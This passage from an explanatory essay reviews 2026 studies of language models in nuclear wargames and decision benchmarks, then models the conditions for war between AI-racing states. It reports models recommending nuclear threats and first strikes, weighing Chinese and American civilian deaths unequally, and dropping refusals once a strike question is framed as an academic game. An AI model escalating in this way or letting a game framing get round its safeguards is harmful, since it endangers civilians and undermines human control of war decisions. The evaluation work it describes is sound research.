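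Deadlines can also help models agree. In the negotiations in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), models reached agreement when they had a limited number of turns or were reminded of the urgency on each turn. They did much worse when they were told only at the start how many seconds they had. Payne's games probably turned out differently because of what happened when time ran out. If both sides get nothing without a deal, a deadline gives both a reason to concede. In Payne's games, whichever side was ahead at the deadline won, so the losing side had a reason to gamble.

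### Higher stakes and different countries

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions. The researchers, from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate, and the model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The other scenarios covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses in total.

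To raise the stakes, Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to the escalation scenarios. Typically, the first said that analysts saw a threat to national survival, and the second said that some decision makers favoured a strategic nuclear strike. The table shows how often each model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. The two columns for countries combine all the wordings.

| Model | No added sentences | Both sentences added | Advising the United States | Advising North Korea | Same answer in all five runs |
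|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 11% | 8% | 14% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16% | 24% | 13% | 39% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 10% | 6% | 20% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 13% | 10% | 33% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21% | 25% | 13% | 55% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 17% | 10% | 30% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 10% | 6% | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 14% | 17% | 12% | 33% | 37% |

The sentences made a statistically significant difference for three models: DeepSeek (8.3 percentage points), GPT-5.2 (4.2) and GLM (4.1). When the second sentence raised a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's increase was significant.

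These results don't show how models respond to existential stakes alone, because Jensen and colleagues never added the sentence about survival without the one suggesting a nuclear strike. A model might recommend more nuclear threats because survival is at stake, or because the prompt has just mentioned a nuclear strike. Separating these explanations would take two more versions of each scenario, one with only the threat to survival and one with only the suggested strike.

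Almost all the nuclear recommendations were threats. Every model recommended actually using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its responses, and Claude never did. This looks far more restrained than how models behaved in Payne's games, but the models in the benchmark gave a single piece of advice, weren't trying to win anything, and never had to deal with an opponent's reply.

Changing the country had a bigger effect than raising the stakes. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. The researchers avoid calling this bias. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a follow-up test a quarter of the responses for China cited its no-first-use policy. Even so, two states that consult the same model in the same crisis may get quite different advice.

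The enemy's identity can also affect a model's decisions. Fitoussi (2026) tested newer models in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*. In one scenario, the only way to save 1,000 civilians was a strike that would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the civilians it would kill were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. The result did not hold for Claude Opus 5.5. This was a small, informal test by one person, but it suggests that a planner could weigh equal numbers of deaths differently even if nobody set it to do so.

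The models' answers also varied when the same situation was repeated. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation may come from the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled each time, although no model strongly favoured any position. If a model recommended a nuclear threat in one run out of five on average, officers who asked it five times would have a 67% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. An officer who wanted support for a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one.

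A model can answer consistently without being restrained. Gemini gave the most consistent answers of any model but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses.

### Where the escalation comes from

Simulated crises don't always escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe three wargames between Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. In the first, the models set their own goals. They made some nuclear demonstrations but found a way out of the crisis. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

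League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game cause the escalation. They ran each version only a few times and don't report how many runs turned nuclear, so their result is little more than a good reason to run a larger experiment. Their games also differed from Payne's in that players could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu.

The rules of Payne's simulation partly support their suspicion. Whichever side took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but dead civilians and ruined cities did not count towards the result. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no settlement could be preferable to fighting for both sides. In the bargaining model's terms, the scoring rule had a loss weight close to zero. A language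 model that played to win had little reason to concede anything, and in one game GPT-5.2 described territory as "the only victory metric".

The rules can't fully explain the models' behavior, because different models played the same game very differently. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 playing itself stayed at nuclear signalling for 40 turns. In the first-strike scenario, Gemini launched an all-out attack on turn 4. Claude wrote that its intelligence about the coming attack had "significant gaps", began by returning to the starting line, and eventually won.

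Payne puts more weight on the models themselves, particularly on training that rewards the kinds of answers people rate highly. This training may have taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation until defeat looked certain. Even then, it tried to limit its strikes to military targets and never chose the most escalatory action. Payne points out that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this explanation.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the texts that models learn from. Books and articles on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than how to end a war or live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and officials mostly express their doubts in private. A model trained on public writing would therefore learn a distorted picture of how leaders think.

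An experiment with different languages fits this explanation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, two fictional nations compete for a resource, and only one has nuclear weapons. Launching them destroys the other nation and wins the game. The researcher changed only the language of the prompt, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may well differ from English writing, but developers may also have trained the models' safeguards differently in the two languages.

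League and Dawson found a clearer case of a model repeating what it had read. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever was happening in the simulated world.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its training | Models differ widely in the same scenario | Why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently from one scenario to another |
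| The texts it learned from | Some models recommend fewer strikes in Japanese | Why models that presumably read many of the same texts differ so much |
| The design of the game | Escalation followed when Red got a goal | Why some models hold back under rules that reward escalation |

The explanations are compatible. A goal could lead a model to try to win, the texts could suggest nuclear threats as the way to do it, and training could determine how bad the model's position must be before it makes such threats.

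The list of actions a model can choose from seems to matter less than its goal. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" added, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Across all the topics, the models proposed 40 alternatives, which mostly combined the listed options or added conditions. Only one had a nuclear element, and at least 20 were close to the model's usual answer. League and Dawson's third game also suggests that models can escalate without a list of actions, once they have something to win.

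### Can these games tell us about war?

Panda and Reddie's more basic objection is that wargames are used to study how people make decisions under pressure, and a game between language models has no people in it. They think such a game can teach us about the models, but very little about a nuclear crisis with humans in charge.

This is a strong objection to using such games to predict what governments would do. It is weaker when the aim is to predict how an AI war planner would behave, since the model is then the subject of the study. League and Dawson make a similar reply, and expect future decisions to come from teams of people and AI. But none of these experiments studied such a team. A commander might ignore a model that recommended a nuclear threat, or might take the recommendation as permission. To find out, researchers would need to compare officers' decisions with and without the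 model's advice.

How researchers pose the question may also affect the answer. In the Japanese experiment, several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model may be more willing to destroy a fictional country than to advise a real officer to destroy a real one, but its safeguards could also fail in an official planning exercise that looks like a game.

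A game with free-form moves needs a referee to decide what each move achieves, and that referee may itself be a language model. In the position paper *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) warns that an AI referee's rulings can escalate a crisis. Matlin argues that militaries should use open-ended wargames to look for faults in AI systems, but should not let the results influence plans or policy without a documented safety case that others can audit.

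### Tests that would separate the conditions

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one scenario and one fixed version of a model. Half the games would give the players a goal, and half would let them choose their own. Within each half, some games would use a menu of moves and others would let the players write their own. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs. The experiment would show whether goals or menus matter more, but it wouldn't test the influence of training texts, because every run would use the same model. To test that, researchers could train one copy of the model on additional writing about ending wars and another on additional writing about deterrence, then give both the same crisis.

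The bargaining model suggests a way to test each condition for war separately. The test starts with the running example and an even split of the stake, where a rational planner waits. It then changes one number just enough that the planner should attack.

| Condition | How these experiments treated it | A change that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger stakes | Raised together with a suggested strike or a deadline | Raise the stake from 1 to 2.5 and keep the damage the same |
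| First-strike advantage | Stated in one of Payne's scenarios, built into Chupilkin's game | Raise each side's chance of winning when it attacks first from 60% to 75% |
| Lasting shift in power | Stated in Payne's power-transition scenarios | In the two-period example, cut A's later chance of winning from 45% to 35% |
| Suspicion | Payne described one leader as unpredictable throughout | Raise the chance of an unprovoked attack from 20% to 40% |
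| Low loss weight | Not varied | Tell the planner to count 40% of its own side's losses instead of all of them |
| Vulnerable planner | Not included | With a 30% chance of an unprovoked attack, cut A's chance of winning when struck first from 40% to 15% |

None of these experiments varied one of the six conditions while holding the others fixed, so the separate effect of each condition remains untested. In every power-transition game, the output of Payne's models mentioned acting before the balance of power shifted. But the prompts had stated that one side was rising and that this was its moment, so the models may only have been repeating their instructions.

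A model that switches between waiting and attacking after the change would be doing what the theory predicts. One that attacks both before and after would have a tendency to escalate that its incentives don't explain, and one that waits both times would have a restraint they don't explain. Researchers could also present the same numbers as a price war between two companies. If a model waited in the business version and attacked in the military one, the text about war in its training data would be a likely cause.

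Researchers need many runs to detect small effects. The added sentences raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear recommendations from 12.8% to 17.0%. Researchers would need about 1,100 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If a new goal raised the rate from 10% to 50%, about 20 runs of each would be enough. More runs only make the measurement of one model more precise, so researchers would have to repeat the whole experiment on other models.

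Tests would also have to cover finished planning tools. Jensen and colleagues expect a model to behave differently once a developer has added its own instructions, documents and software. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), a summary by the company behind Thunderforge, recommends repeated runs and varied wording, but cautions that a model tested this way would not necessarily be ready to inform national security decisions.

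## How likely the conditions are in a confrontation between states using AI

Tests should change one condition at a time, but a real crisis would probably change several at once. Changes that are harmless separately can then rule out a deal. Suppose three things get slightly worse for both states in the running example. New weapons raise each state's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.65 if it strikes first, and cut it from 0.4 to 0.35 if the other side does. Each planner counts only 80% of its own side's losses, and each sees a 10% chance that the other side will attack regardless of any offer. The least share either side will accept is then

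(p_f − q × p_s) / (1 − q) − w × c.

| What gets worse | Least share each side will accept | Both demands added together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 80% |
| Suspicion | 42% | 84% |
| Loss weight | 44% | 88% |
| First-strike advantage | 45% | 90% |
| Suspicion and loss weight | 46% | 92% |
| Suspicion and first-strike advantage | 48% | 97% |
| Loss weight and first-strike advantage | 49% | 98% |
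| All three | 52% | 105% |

After any one or two of these changes, there is still a deal that both sides prefer to attacking, but after all three there is none. Separately, the changes use up about 4, 8 and 10 points of the 20-point margin, so a reviewer who checked each one alone would find that a deal was still possible. Together they use up 25 points, more than their sum of 22, because suspicion does more harm when striking first brings a larger advantage.

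A small improvement on both sides can also restore the deal. It would be enough to lower suspicion from 10% to 3%, raise the loss weight from 0.8 to 0.92, or cut the first-strike advantage from 0.30 to 0.26.

Different conditions can have the same effect. If the stake grows by a quarter and the damage from war stays the same, c falls from 0.2 to 0.16, just as it would with a loss weight of 0.8. Two planners that counted every loss could therefore fall in the last row of the table during a dispute over something unusually valuable.

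A single event can also worsen several conditions at once. For example, news of a rival's new weapon might raise both the first-strike advantage and suspicion. Multiplying separate probability estimates for each condition would therefore understate the danger.

### Who would attack to stop a rival's AI?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. After working through three scenarios, they judged that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but thought a preventive war was more likely to be fought to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks. These are expert judgements, since no state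 has yet faced the choice.

Clark's newsletter *Import AI 430* quotes the four variables in Burdette and Demelash's framework: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well the available kinds of preventive action would work, what those actions would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The last is close to suspicion, q, but also covers a rival that would make excessive demands once stronger.

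An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. They would also have to believe that force could prevent the shift without starting a general war. Few leaders are likely to hold all these beliefs at once, which is a good reason to expect such attacks to be rare.

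The example with two prizes, one in each of two periods, suggests why a state with a monopoly might be more dangerous than one trying to prevent a monopoly. Suppose A has AGI and a 90% chance of winning a war now, but B will catch up by the second period, making the odds even. War is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6 to A. If A keeps the peace, it can get the whole first prize and 0.7 of the second, for a total of 1.7, so it prefers peace by only 0.1.

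Now suppose A is the lagging state. Its chance of winning is 50% today and will fall to 10% once B has AGI. War is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.8 to A, and peace is worth up to 1.3. A's chance of winning falls by 40 percentage points in both cases, but A is much closer to attacking when it has the monopoly, because it would probably win.

A state with AGI might also lose less in a war. If A's loss falls from 0.2 to 0.05 in the first case, war is worth 1.75 and A attacks. In the second case, A would hold back even if its loss were zero. But a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons would keep A's losses far above 0.05, and Fearon argues in a 2025 chapter that AI will not remove that ability. A lagging state might also try sabotage, which can succeed without winning a war.

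### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The nearest precedent is the choice states have faced when a rival was trying to build nuclear weapons. Ten countries have built them, including South Africa, which later gave them up. No foreign state deliberately bombed any of those ten programmes before it had produced a weapon. But Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran in 2025. States have also attacked nuclear sites during wars that had other causes, such as the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s.

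Israel and the United States had nuclear weapons, and the three countries they attacked did not. Israel was also trying to remain the only nuclear-armed state in its region, so these cases fit Burdette and Demelash's view that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly. But when the United States had a monopoly, it did not attack the Soviet programme, nor did it attack the Chinese programme in the 1960s. The counts can't measure how often a worried rival attacks, because many countries gave up their programmes for other reasons, and rivals sometimes used sanctions or sabotage instead of bombing.

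The comparison with AI is imperfect. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either could retaliate for an attack on its AI projects in a way that Iraq and Syria could not. Bombing might also achieve less, because a reactor takes years to rebuild but a state can keep copies of an AI model in many places. However, a small nuclear arsenal mainly protects its owner from invasion, while some leaders expect AGI to give its owner lasting dominance, which would be a stronger reason to attack.

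An attacker would also find it harder to know when to act. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps points out that nuclear weapons are visible and countable, while progress in AI is hidden in data, code and private computer clusters. Miles Brundage replies that the most advanced AI still needs vast computing resources, which rivals can track through the few companies that make the chips and through data centres' electricity use. Both points seem right. A state could know where its rival's large data centres were without knowing what they were running or how close the rival was to a breakthrough.

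Governments have made this kind of mistake about physical weapons too. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. It also cites the claims that both the George W. Bush administration and Saddam Hussein made about nonexistent Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

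### How large and lasting is the American lead?

The American lead rests partly on computing power. In 2025, American companies such as Nvidia and their partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands produced most of the world's advanced AI chips, as Brundage notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. China may make a larger share over time. The bargaining model requires the probability of winning a war, which nobody can calculate from a lead in chips.

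Brundage judged in 2025 that other states would not be far behind the United States in AI by default, because AI companies were years away from being able to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their models. A state that stole a model would still need computers to adapt and run it, so China could close a gap in model quality faster than a gap in the number of copies it could run.

Theft makes a preventive attack less attractive by giving the lagging state another way to catch up. In the example where A's later chance of winning falls to 20%, stealing the rival's technology would remove A's motive to attack if the theft kept that chance above 40%. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China develops it first. It also suggests rehearsing when and how Washington might act to prevent China from developing it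 first.

CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The country would have to use it for particular tasks that it does more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS describes several ways AGI could shift power, including faster economic growth, new military capabilities and more influence over the world's information. It also lists large-scale loss of control over the AI, which could weaken the leading state. If CNAS is right, a lagging state should be less sure that its rival's breakthrough will leave it permanently weaker.

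### What leaders say about AI

Mueller points out that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, so their public statements are worth examining, although they are imperfect evidence of those beliefs. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reports that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". According to the US National Security Strategy, AI "will decide the future", and in its latest five-year plan China promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in the field.

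According to AI Frontiers, policymakers have come to see AI as winner-take-all, unlike earlier military technologies. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched 17 capital ships to Britain's 29 (59%), but its fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700 (16%). AI Frontiers argues that leaders probably would not accept either ratio in AI capability. This is plausible, but talk of winning may be meant to attract investment or votes. Even a leader who sincerely believes that AI will decide the future may see no benefit in bombing a data centre.

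Chinese leaders may be less focused on AGI than these statements suggest. CNAS concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Delaney observes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. If so, many of them don't currently hold the belief that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous.

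American commentators called the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a "Sputnik moment" because it was better than they had expected. A similar surprise in Beijing could quickly persuade Chinese leaders that AGI was real, just as they learned how far behind they were. Lonergan adds that China sees AI as a possible danger to the Communist Party as well as to the country. The party's leaders could therefore consider a dispute existential even if the country's survival was not at stake.

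### First strikes and suspicion

AI Frontiers reports a widespread belief that AI favours whichever side strikes first in every kind of conventional war. Military leaders held a similar belief about railways and fast-firing artillery before the First World War, but both turned out to favour the defender. Reiter counted few preemptive wars, which is somewhat reassuring. But new weapons are dangerous while people are still learning what they can do, and AI is changing so quickly that this learning may take a long time.

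According to AI Frontiers, leaders traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and choose a response. Boost-glide weapons, such as China's DF-27 and the American Dark Eagle, can use AI-enabled navigation to manoeuvre around sensors, which could cut that time to less than ten minutes. A state with secure submarines can still wait out an attack and retaliate later, so shorter warning doesn't by itself give the attacker an advantage. It matters most for leaders who doubt that their weapons or command systems would survive.

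As for suspicion, there is evidence that American and Chinese experts can badly misread each other. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One simulation can't show how often this would happen in a real crisis, but it does show that a rational, cautious adversary can raise a planner's estimate of q while trying to lower it.

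AI can add to the confusion in a crisis. In recent Chinese wargames, according to AI Frontiers, participants practised ways to "break intelligence", with each side's AI trying to distort what the other saw. Leaders in the United States and Pakistan have reacted to AI-generated images and have spread some themselves. An AI planner that relied on the same sources would need to work out what was fake, probably with little time.

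### Pledges of human control

Jensen and colleagues list seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised, in some form, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in 2024, and a US law for fiscal 2025 also calls for keeping a person in the loop.

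After Xi met Trump in September 2026, China's account of the meeting stated that "AI must be kept under human control". The American account announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. Lonergan describes these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other, rather than arms control. They don't limit what either country can build, and neither side can verify or enforce them.

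Leaders have good reasons to keep the nuclear pledges anyway. AI Frontiers argues that few politicians would give up the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, currently Xi, can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for a system to make nuclear decisions. The requests were public, so a secret project would not appear among them.

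The nuclear pledges matter less for AI war planners that advise people because, as Jensen and colleagues note, a language model can still shape the assessments and options that reach the leader who makes the final choice. The pledges also don't cover conventional operations, where armed forces are adopting AI much faster and where a war between the United States and China would probably begin.

The 2026 war with Iran is the closest thing to a test of this kind of human control. AI helped American and Israeli forces choose thousands of targets and apparently increased the number they could strike, but AI Frontiers says nobody has linked the decision to go to war to AI. It adds that the war may have been partly about nuclear weapons, which would make it another case of human leaders attacking a weaker state's nuclear programme.

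### What people did in RAND's exercises

If people keep the final decision, it matters how they respond to the same conditions. RAND has studied this in its Infinite Potential exercises, in which officials, researchers and people from industry face a crisis involving advanced AI. By October 2025 the project had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours, according to Girven, a RAND researcher. That is about 13 people per session.

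*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players advised the US president. They first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed what it considered the threshold for AGI, and asked for the government's support.

The players' advice depended heavily on whether they thought being first would bring a lasting advantage. Players who thought it would recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required skipping the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

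The same briefing therefore led people to opposite recommendations. This supports Mueller's argument about beliefs and means that human control does not guarantee restraint. People who expect permanent defeat may recommend drastic action, just as an AI planner would. They may also have less time to notice the planner's mistakes if they skip the procedures meant to catch them.

Players also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a claim to have built AGI was true and whether the resulting advantage would last. Such an assessment could prevent an attack based on a false alarm, but it could also encourage an attack if it confirmed that the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

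The exercises are better evidence of how people reason than of how often they would choose war. All the players in Two Moonshots advised the American side, so there was no Chinese team to misread their decisions, as one did in Swaine's simulation. The players also did not face the consequences of being wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as the US National Security Council's principals and had to respond to rogue AI agents. In such a crisis, the danger may not come from a rival state.

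### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps's case for a faster race also depends on openness. Kreps assumes that governments and companies could observe one another's progress through published test results, disclosures about new models and estimates of computing power. Kreps compares the uncertain period before AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

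Brundage draws a different lesson from the Cold War, which became fairly stable only after governments had spent years developing ideas about deterrence, talking to each other and building trust between their armed forces. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, which would leave no time for such preparation.

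These readings of history are compatible. Roughly, halving the length of a race makes it safer only if the danger in each year less than doubles. Nobody has measured how much shorter the race would be or how much more dangerous each year would be.

Brundage does have evidence that competition makes companies less careful. In 2025, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. If military suppliers behave the same way, they are more likely to deliver an AI war planner whose objective leaves out losses. A faster race could then reduce the weight the planner gives to losses while increasing suspicion and the first-strike advantage.

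Kreps hopes that AGI could reduce the danger by forecasting how a crisis would unfold. If rivals' systems made similar forecasts, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other. This could help when both sides overestimate their chances of winning. It would not solve the commitment problem, because a declining state can have a reason to attack even when both sides agree about the future. A more accurate forecast that its rival was about to become much stronger would make that reason clearer. Kreps also accepts that shared systems could spread mistaken assumptions to everyone who relied on them.

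Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast, so governments may get the speed Kreps wanted whether or not they get the openness. The new channel for AI incidents could provide a little openness, but Brundage warns that even a hotline may be too slow for a crisis between automated systems unless governments have prepared for such a crisis.
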